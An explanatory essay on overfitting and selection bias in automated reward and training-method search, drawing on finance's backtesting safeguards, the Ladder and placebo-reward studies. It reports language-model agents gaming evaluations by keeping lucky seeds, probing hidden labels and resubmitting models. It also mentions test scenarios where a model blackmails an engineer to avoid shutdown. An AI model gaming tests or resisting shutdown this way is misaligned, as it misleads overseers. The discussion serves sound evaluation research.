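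Counting tokens instead of candidates changed the results less than the paper's title suggests. Evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal tokens. Removing cheating programs made a much bigger difference. On a scheduling problem, the best evolutionary program appeared to be five times as good as independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Among programs that scheduled all 300, evolution's lead was 2%. The comparison somewhat favors independent sampling, because the comparison ends while the evolutionary searches are still improving.

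In reward search, training costs far more than everything else, so Li and colleagues, who built ARBO, measure a search by its number of candidates. That works if every candidate gets the same amount of training. Total training time is a better measure for methods such as EvoNav and ORSO, which vary the amount. EvoNav used ten times as many language-model tokens as CARD, but the tokens cost only 21 cents, compared with $4.60 for the training.

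## Setting aside tests that the search does not see

If a search never uses a set of test data, the winner's score on that data needs no correction for selection bias, however many candidates were tried. This holds only the first time the designer tests on that data, because once the designer changes something in response to the result, the data has become part of the search.

### Gaps between training and test data

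Traders split their data by date, as FactorBench does, because a random split would put similar neighbouring days in both the training and test sets. A split by date still leaks some information across the boundary. Suppose a trader scores an alpha by the return over the next 20 trading days and sets aside days 501 to 600 for testing. The score for day 490 depends on the price on day 510, so choosing an alpha partly for its score on day 490 fits it to a price from the test period.

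Purging removes these overlaps. The trader drops days 481 to 500 from the training data, since the returns for those days run into the test period. Some traders also train on data from after the test period, to make the most of a short history. They then also drop days 601 to 620, because the returns for the last test days run into those days.

An embargo leaves out a further stretch of training data after the test period, because formulas also look backward. A 50-day average price on day 630 still includes many of the prices used to compute the test results, and the last average to include any of them is on day 669. With purging and an embargo through day 669, the trader would lose 89 days of training data to protect 100 days of test data. With a single split that puts the test period last, the trader would lose only 20 days.

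Test questions for a language model have no such order, but they can still overlap. If ten maths questions are the same problem with different numbers, a random split will probably put some on each side. A designer can prevent this by sorting the questions into families and keeping each family on one side. Questions in the same family aren't independent, so the test scores will be noisier than they would be with the same number of independent questions.

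### How repeated looks wear out a test set

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how someone can get a high test score while knowing nothing about the answers. They had in mind machine-learning contests, where teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores on hidden labels. Their attack has three steps:

1. Submit many files of random yes-or-no guesses.
2. Keep the files that score above 50%.
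3. For each label, submit the answer that most of the kept files gave.

Each kept file is right slightly more often than wrong, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 labels, the combined file should score about 55% with 200 random files and about 61% with 1,000. On any other labels it would still get 50%.

The best single file out of 200 would reach only about 52%, and the best of 1,000 about 53%, as the earlier formula for the best of *N* noise scores predicts. The formula would badly underestimate the luck in the combined file because it assumes that nobody used the scores of some candidates to build another. Reward searches do this all the time, for example when a language model combines parts of two high-scoring rewards. These searches aren't designed to exploit the test, but they can fit its quirks in the same way.

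According to *The Generic Holdout*, if a researcher fixes the questions in advance, the number that a data set can be used to answer reliably can grow exponentially with its size. If each question depends on earlier answers and the researcher takes no precautions, the number grows only in proportion to the size.

### Revealing less with each look

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each submission reveals. If a new score beats the best so far by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.02 and a previous best of 0.70, it reports 0.70 for a candidate that scores 0.71 and 0.74 for one that scores 0.735.

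This blocks the attack because most random files now get the same reply. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the labels. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test examples, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack grows with the square root of *k*/*n*.

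They also give a version that calculates the margin from the data, as one standard error of the difference between the new candidate's score and the old best score on the same examples. If two models answer the same 400 questions and differ in correctness on 40 of them, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points. Blum and Hardt call this significance test mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for the number of submissions.

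A team of agents needs to share one Ladder, because agents that share their findings are like a single contestant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program, Thresholdout, that has both the training data and the held-out data. When a researcher submits a candidate, the program compares its average score on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the researcher gets back only the training score and learns that it seems to hold up. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program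 stops returning scores.

A second program in the same paper, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, which reveal far less than exact scores. Its reasoning is simple enough to use without the program. Ten answers have at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations, so they can lead the researcher to at most 1,024 different next candidates. If each candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing by luck, the chance that the next one does so is at most about 1 in 100.

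The formal guarantees require very large test sets. To measure 100 candidates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence for all of them together, a designer needs about 1,700 test questions if the candidates are fixed in advance. For 100 candidates chosen one after another, Dwork and colleagues' main theorem requires about 5.5 million, even with a budget of one, and the Ladder's theorem requires hundreds of thousands. These guarantees hold for any possible search strategy, so ordinary searches should need far fewer questions, but a designer with only a few hundred can use the idea without getting the formal guarantee.

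Reusing a held-out test does not always cause much harm. Blum and Hardt reran a photo-rating contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. They found little overfitting on the original leaderboard, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. They suggest that people who only check whether a new attempt clearly beats their last one are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

Designers working in a simulator can often avoid the problem by generating new test episodes for every evaluation. They still need to hold out other kinds of tasks, since new episodes of the same task share its peculiarities.

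### What a reward search can hold out

A trading formula has to work at a later time. A reward function may have to work under several kinds of change, and a separate held-out test can check each one:

| Held out | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Tasks or layouts | The reward works only in the situations used for the search |
| Benchmarks | The trained model learned one test's format or wording |
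| Learning algorithms and settings | The reward suits one way of training |
| Base models | The reward relies on something that one model already does |
| Scale | The reward works only for small models or short training runs |

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the third row. They define a reward *R*₁ as overfitted to a training setup *D*₁ if some other reward *R*₂ does worse in that setup but better across the full range of setups *D*:

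$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[F(R_1)] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[F(R_2)] \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{D}[F(R_1)] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[F(R_2)]$$

*F* is again the fitness of the trained policy, and a setup includes the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment.

They used a version of the grid with food and water from Singh and colleagues' experiments. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and fitness was the total number of steps during training on which the agent was not hungry. They tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, training ten agents on each. Then they changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and ranked the reward functions again.

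The rankings hardly agreed. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so the rankings agreed on only about 52% to 56% of pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. They also used four learning algorithms to test 107 rewards written by people. The highest tau between two algorithms' rankings was 0.25, for two closely related algorithms, and four of the six comparisons were slightly negative.

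Part of this disagreement could be noise, because ten training runs don't measure a reward exactly. To separate noise from real disagreement, a designer would also compare rankings from two batches of runs with identical settings. But some of the differences were real. One reward scored about 232,000 with the DDQN algorithm and only 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this reward for its large gap, so they trained with it 30 more times and got averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half, as expected from selection bias, but it was still large.

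They then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 whose results could be assessed, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that one of their discarded rewards beat their final choice by more than 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms.

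The 68% figure depends on a fairly low threshold. Over 5,000 episodes, 20,000 points is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, and a discarded reward could pass the threshold with any of three algorithms. A final choice counted as overfitted even if it did better with the other two. Some cases were extreme, though. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,000.

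The participants also had trouble with the first row of the table. A reward encoded the task correctly if an ideal agent would eat as often as possible under it. This was true of 83% of the final rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Under some of the incorrect rewards, the best strategy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so a participant who trained only a few could miss the difficult layouts.

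Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, argue that designers should judge a reward separately from the algorithm that will learn from it, and they treat tuning by trial and error as a warning sign. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) helped participants judge rewards this way by showing them how closely each reward's ranking of 12 recorded attempts matched an expert's. This comparison doesn't require training an agent.

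If the designer will only ever use a reward with one algorithm and one model, a good fit to that pair is an advantage. Holding out algorithms for testing makes sense when somebody will reuse the reward or upgrade the training code. It also makes sense to hold out larger models if the developer plans to train them later, as many do.

### Nine agents and unlimited scoring

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program let language-model agents search for training methods and then tested the winning methods elsewhere. The candidates were whole training methods rather than reward functions, but the selection problem is the same.

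In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a strong model trained on the correct labels.

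Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. Each started from a different rough idea, and they shared code and findings. Their best method scored 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

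Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original search, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The half-point improvement was within the noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the model's own judgments well enough, so a better version might work. They tried only one method at this scale, which isn't enough to say how often such methods transfer.

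The 0.97 came from a test set that the agents could query without limit. They never saw the labels, but a remote program scored their predictions. Wen and colleagues say this made it "essentially" a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. For the five examples they were least sure about, agents also changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose.

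A Ladder would probably have stopped the second trick, because changing one answer in a large test set moves the score by less than the margin. It would have helped less against lucky seeds, since a lucky enough seed can still raise the score by more than the margin. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

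Part of the test set came from different data sources than the training set, but this was not enough protection either. On the maths and coding tasks, some methods exploited patterns in the data and still did well on the test questions from other sources, because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several data sets and testing the result on entirely new ones.

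### Hidden benchmarks and audits

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a stricter design. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

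The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

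Each kind of misbehaviour also had a hidden benchmark, and the agents searched under a user account that could not read its data. Some hidden benchmarks differed more from the visible ones than others. The one for deception was a separate data set, the one for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads) involved using tools, and the one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents already knew.

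When the search ended, the researchers chose the leading method that scored highest on the hidden benchmark, so they describe that benchmark as a validation set for this choice. The final tests used Petri, a tool in which one language model makes up new scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers didn't use the Petri results to select anything in this experiment.

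Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible benchmarks. The top method in each search also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers chose the top method using only the visible scores, so this comparison is fair. The selected methods also beat the untrained model in nearly all the audits, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

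The best methods also outscored 30 proposals from 28 safety researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the winning score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The safety researchers also could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

Two further experiments suggest that the variety of visible benchmarks mattered a lot. In one, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on one unseen benchmark it closed only 2.0%, and on another it did worse than no training (−11.9%). In the other experiment, three teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each and scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero. The agents overfitted to their benchmarks even though they never saw any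 of the test questions.

The audits also show how little the last part of a search may add. For two kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers audited methods from different positions in the ranking. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| At about the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
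| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Four methods per problem are too few to show whether progress stopped there or just slowed down. But if the top half of a ranking is this close in real use, a designer loses little by choosing among the leaders on other grounds, such as validation scores or simplicity.

Agents again tried to exploit noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three in its search, but none became a reported result.

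The check for side effects was weaker than the other tests. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but with only 200 to 300 questions per subject, the check could miss a drop of 11 points or more. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed the check. A held-out test has to be large enough to detect the amount of harm the designer cares about.

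In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to score better on the Petri audit. The retraining closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions against Petri, so the 65% comes from the same test that guided the search, and confirming it would take a different test.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

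A test can also lose its value if the training data resembles it too closely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations, which lowered the rate to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But separate automated audits of a wider range of behaviour showed no such improvement. If the researchers had looked only at the original test, they would have thought the problem was almost solved.

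The next dataset looked quite different from the test and consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of cases similar to it, and it did better on the audit.

For a trader, an embargo keeps training data away from the test period in time. Here the useful distance is in content. A low rate of misbehaviour on the original test is much stronger evidence after training on advice conversations than after training on near-copies of the test. For a reward search, this means the designer should check what the candidates reward as well as what data the agents could read. An agent that knows only a benchmark's name and purpose can still write a reward that targets its format. (A model may also have seen a public benchmark during its original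 training.)

### A split into three tiers

A designer can combine these precautions by dividing the available tests into three tiers before the search starts.

| Tier | What goes in it | Who sees the scores | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Several benchmarks or groups of tasks | The agents | After every trial |
| Validation | At least one benchmark from a different source | The designer | Once for each finalist |
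| Test | A different kind of evaluation, on the model and training setup intended for real use | The designer | Once, for the final choice |

The designer should keep the number of finalists small. If three equally good finalists each have a standard error of 2 points on the validation set, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With 20 finalists, it will be about 3.7 points too high. The test tier gives an estimate without this bias, as long as the designer retrains the winner with new seeds.

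The test tier should match the intended use. New layouts and seeds may be enough for a reward that will train one small robot, but a reward meant for a much larger language model needs at least a few runs on a larger model.

These rules would help keep the last tier sealed:

1. Keep the test data and the program that scores it where the agents can't reach them.
2. Before opening the tier, freeze the chosen reward, the training code and the settings.
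3. Write down the baseline, the number of seeds, the main measure and the result that would count as a pass. Include a limit for side effects, and check that the test is large enough to detect a breach.
4. Run the chosen reward and the baseline on the same tests, and record the result whatever it is.
5. If a run crashes for a technical reason, repeat it with the same seed. Don't repeat a run because its score was disappointing.
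6. If the reward fails and the search continues, move the opened tests to the validation tier and use new ones next time.

The last rule is the hardest to follow, and a designer under pressure will be tempted to make one small change and run the same test again. Splitting the test tier into two or three sealed parts at the start makes this less likely, because a second attempt can then use fresh tests, but each part will be smaller and its results noisier. If the sealed parts run out, the designer can usually write new tasks or commission another audit.

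## Finding leaks and rewards that work for the wrong reason

Trial counts, shrinkage and sealed tests guard against luck. They do little about leakage, which is information that reaches a candidate or its evaluation and wouldn't be available in real use.

### A planted leak

Gencay planted a leak to check whether his statistical tests would detect it. He gave one trading rule the next day's return for each stock and ran it through the same evaluation as his other strategies. Its yearly Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design years and 51.5 in the held-out years. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum, so it passed despite the leak.

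The deflated Sharpe ratio only measures whether a score is too high to be luck, and 34.7 is. Even a million trials with the same spread as in his main search would put the luck threshold at only about 2.3. The probability of backtest overfitting doesn't detect the leak either, because a rule that uses future data ranks first however the data is divided.

Testing on the held-out years failed to expose the leak for a different reason. It can expose a rule that fits quirks of the design years, but this rule used the next day's return, which the program supplied in 2023 just as it had in 2019. Live trading would have exposed the leak at once, because the next day's return would not yet have been available.

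Gencay advises suspecting the data whenever a Sharpe ratio reaches two digits. Smaller leaks are harder to spot. If the same rule had used the next day's return on only one day in a hundred and held no position on the others, its annual Sharpe ratio would have been about 1.4, which looks like the result of an ordinary good strategy.

Gencay makes the leak impossible to use. The language-model agent in his system can build strategies only by calling tools, not by writing code. The tools accept only features from an approved list, which excludes the next day's return. The agent can shift a price series back in time but not forward, and the program delays every trade by a day. Gencay considers a written instruction to avoid future data much weaker, because a strategy can still use whatever data the program exposes.

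An approved list blocks only the leaks that somebody has thought of. Gencay discloses that his own stock data still has one. He started from a current list of large companies, so the data leaves out most of the companies that disappeared during the period it covers, and the strategies had little chance to lose money on them.

A trading formula must never use future data, but a reward function can use the answers to training questions, since nobody needs the reward once training ends. It must not have access to the answers to validation and test questions. A designer can enforce this by passing the reward program only the question, the model's response and the training answer, and running it where it can't open other files. The policy also mustn't have any information during the test that it will lack in real use.

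### What a language model remembers

Restricting a language model's inputs doesn't remove the information it learned in training. GPT-4.1, which generated Gencay's strategies, came out in 2025, so its training data probably included text about much of the held-out period.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares surged in July 2020 after news of a loan. A model's training text probably includes both the loan announcement and the next day's articles about the surge. If a researcher shows the model only the announcement and asks how the shares will react, its answer may therefore be recalled from those articles rather than forecast from the announcement.

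Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, only a company's ticker symbol and the dates around an earnings announcement, and asked whether the stock would beat the market. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and 53.3% of the time for later ones. The second figure is based on at most 169 announcements, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points and the drop could be partly chance.

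Wang's other results support the same conclusion. He ran each trading agent twice on the same announcements, once with the company's name and once with names and dates masked. Four of 28 versions predicted the direction significantly better than chance, and all four had seen the names. With names visible, one agent built on Google's Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff but lost about 0.25% per announcement after it.

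*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared the agents' performance in the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024, because the market rose by about 13% in both periods. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. Memory of the earlier period may not explain the whole drop, because ratios measured over six months are very noisy and the agents' developers may have tuned them on earlier years. In a more direct test, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with a random walk, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

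Testing only on dates after the cutoff usually leaves too short a period for reliable conclusions, according to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026). The paper instead estimates what the model would answer from memory alone and subtracts that from its answer. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between performance rankings in 2010 to 2020 and in 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85.

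*DatedGPT* (2026) goes further by training a separate model for each cutoff year, using only text from before that year. This is the closest equivalent to Gencay's approved list, since a model can't recall text it wasn't trained on. But each model trains on only about 100 billion tokens, while today's large models train on trillions.

A language model trained on text about which kinds of stock did well in 2023 can write a formula that does well in a backtest of 2023. When a language model generates the candidates, the final test must therefore use data from after the model's training cutoff, even if no earlier search used the older data.

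### Coin tosses that raise maths scores

Language models have also read many maths problems, and this can make a useless reward look good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Chinese model, with five different rewards. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model write several answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

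| Reward | What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewarding correct answers did. A reward search on this model and benchmark could easily have picked a worthless reward and reported a 20-point improvement.

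Llama and OLMo models, which belong to other families, mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained on the useless rewards. Qwen's gains were also much smaller on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, which were written after the models' training data ended. On those problems, the rewards other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues looked for habits that training might have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it, and those answers were right much more often than the others. After training with the useless rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. The researchers got part of the same benefit without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score by 15 points. The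 same opening lowered a Llama model's score by more than 20 points.

An untrained model with a better prompt is therefore an important baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed several papers reporting such gains and argue that training should at least improve a model more than prompting can, since prompting requires no training.

### Remembered answers or hidden skill

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500 by giving it the first 60% of each problem and letting it continue. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. On a newer benchmark, it completed none of the problems exactly.

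Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as long chains of fractions and squares, and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks inside the model for the switch from reasoning to retrieval.

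However, the new problems were also pure arithmetic, unlike MATH-500, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, whereas the original experiment rewarded only exact ones. Wu and colleagues also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from formatting. The untrained model did much better without the standard chat template, so training partly taught it to cope with the template.

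Shao and colleagues explain this by how the learning algorithm, GRPO, works. It limits how far each update can move a token's probability, usually to 20% of its current value in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so it has no effect. Random updates should therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most, such as writing Python.

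Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both accounts. In their runs on Qwen, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often improved when they switched it off. Random rewards also improved other models, including a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers, whose MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. They think stronger models benefit more because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. But they acknowledge that this Llama's base model and the stronger model had both been exposed to MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation as a cause.

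*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a purely memory-based explanation. It used newly generated school-style arithmetic problems to test versions of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its original training. For the version saved at the end of the main training stage, random rewards raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. The next stage used more selective data, including material aimed at particular tasks. For a version saved shortly after that stage began, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four changed little on average.

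The model couldn't have memorised these problems, though it may have practised similar ones. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. Training seems to have brought out a skill the model already had, with the instruction indicating which skill to use.

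The effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve saved versions from the later stage. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, leaves the explanation open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

Under any of these explanations, a high score after training can come from the model and the training process even if the reward contributed nothing, so a designer doesn't need to know which one is right.

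### Placebos in trading

The portfolios that Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann built from ticker symbols can serve the same purpose as placebos in a medical trial, because any high past returns they have are due to luck.

Gencay's portfolio with random weights was another placebo. Its Sharpe ratio was −0.57 in the design years but 0.55 over the nine held-out years, slightly better than the 0.49 of his trend-following strategy.

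A placebo is only useful if it matches the candidate in everything except the information under test. Wang compared each agent's trades with trades in a random stock from the same sector on the same days. By that standard, buying before every earnings announcement looked very skilful, at the 98th percentile, although it takes no judgment. Most of the replacement stocks presumably weren't about to report earnings, so the comparison measured the usual price rise around earnings announcements. A better placebo for an agent that chooses among announcements is to buy before all of them, and none of Wang's agents reliably beat that.

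A ticker signal usually earns about zero on new data, so traders can use zero as the baseline. A placebo reward, however, can raise a model's score by 20 points, because training changes the model even when the reward contains no information. Reward designers therefore have to measure the placebo score for each model and training setup. Ten placebo runs would add about eight hours at the speed of Ahmadi and colleagues' search.

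### A procedure for placebo rewards

Two placebos would suit most searches on language models. The first shuffles the winning reward's scores among the model's answers to the same question, so the scores are the same but no longer depend on which answer was better. The second rewards only the correct format, which shows how much of the gain comes from producing answers that the scoring program can read. A constant reward doesn't work as a placebo with GRPO, because every answer then gets the average score and the model doesn't change.

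The designer can then test the winner in five steps:

1. Score the untrained model with several prompts, with and without its chat template, and keep the best result as a baseline.
2. Show the model the first 60% of each test problem. If it often completes the rest word for word, replace the benchmark.
3. Train on each placebo with at least five seeds, using the same questions, number of steps and rule for choosing the final version of the model as for the winner.
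4. Retrain with the winning reward on the same number of new seeds. Keep it only if it clearly beats both the placebos and the best prompt.
5. Repeat the comparison on a model from a different family, and score all the trained models on problems written after both models' training cutoffs.

A designer needs several placebo seeds because results can vary widely between them. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, about half the runs improved greatly and the rest hardly at all. If that is the true rate, a designer who runs one placebo has a 50% chance of missing the effect, and one who runs five has a 3% chance. Because results can split this way, the designer should look at the individual scores as well as the averages.

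Retraining the winner removes the selection bias from its score, so a few placebo runs are enough for a fair comparison. Alternatively, one could run a whole search over placebos and compare the two winners. This would show what the search produces from noise, but it would take twice the compute.

The second model has to come from a different family because related models tend to share training data and behaviour. If Shao and colleagues had tested only Qwen models, they could have concluded that rewarding almost anything improves maths performance. Testing on new problems rules out gains from memorised answers, but the OLMo results show that it doesn't rule out gains from skills that any training might bring out. Only the placebo comparison in step 4 separates those gains from the effect of the reward.

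In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the correct reward improved the model by 7.7 points more than the coin-toss reward did. This difference is a better estimate of what the correct answers added than the full 29.1-point gain, but it is still rough because the two rewards may improve the model in different ways. With correct rewards, for example, the model's use of Python rose at first and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words.

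### When the comparison misleads

A good reward can fail to beat a placebo if the model isn't ready to learn from it. Mao and colleagues also tested a very early version of OLMo-2, and correct rewards raised its accuracy by 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.5 for random ones. A designer who tested only that version would have rejected the correct reward, yet the same reward added 79.5 points to the version from the end of the main training stage. A good reward can also fail to stand out when a strong model takes an easy test, because the placebo may already bring the score close to its ceiling.

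A bad reward can also outperform other candidates. Shao and colleagues gave a point to any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and its maths score went up. The model's answers with code were more often right, so this reward does contain information about the score and could beat a shuffled version of itself. It did little for other model families, so testing it on a model from another family would probably have exposed the problem.

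Testing a reward on a second model wouldn't expose a leak in the test. Gencay's rule using the next day's returns would beat every random portfolio, and a reward that could read the test answers would beat every placebo on any model able to learn them. To find such leaks, the designer has to check what the reward program and the policy can read.

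## What changes when a policy is trained against the chosen reward

Testing a formula on past prices doesn't change those prices, but training a policy in effect searches for behaviour that the reward scores too highly. A reward can therefore rank a thousand recorded attempts correctly and still produce bad behaviour, because the policy learns to do something that none of the recordings contain. This is the strongest objection to borrowing finance's methods for reward search.

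### Luck and fixed errors

Suppose the score of any behaviour is its true value plus an error. Part of the error is luck, such as an easy set of test episodes, and changes from run to run. The rest comes from the reward function itself and is the same every time it scores that behaviour. For example, a tidying reward that counts only the objects in view will always give too high a score to a robot that pushes things under the bed.

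If 10,000 possible behaviours have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. The formula for the best of *N* puts the top score about 3.86 of these standard deviations, or 4.3 units, above the average. On average, 3.45 of those units are true value and 0.86 are error.

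Measuring the winner again gives 3.45 on average if the errors are random, which removes the overstatement, but 4.3 every time if the errors are fixed. Retraining with a new seed doesn't help much with fixed errors either, because the reward still overrates the same behaviour and the new policy will tend to find it. The deflated Sharpe ratio and similar corrections can only confirm that the score is repeatable.

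A designer who judges policies by a separate fitness measure has some protection, because that measure may not share the reward's mistakes. But the measure will have fixed errors of its own, and a search over many rewards will favour those whose policies happen to exploit these errors.

### Why the shape of the errors matters

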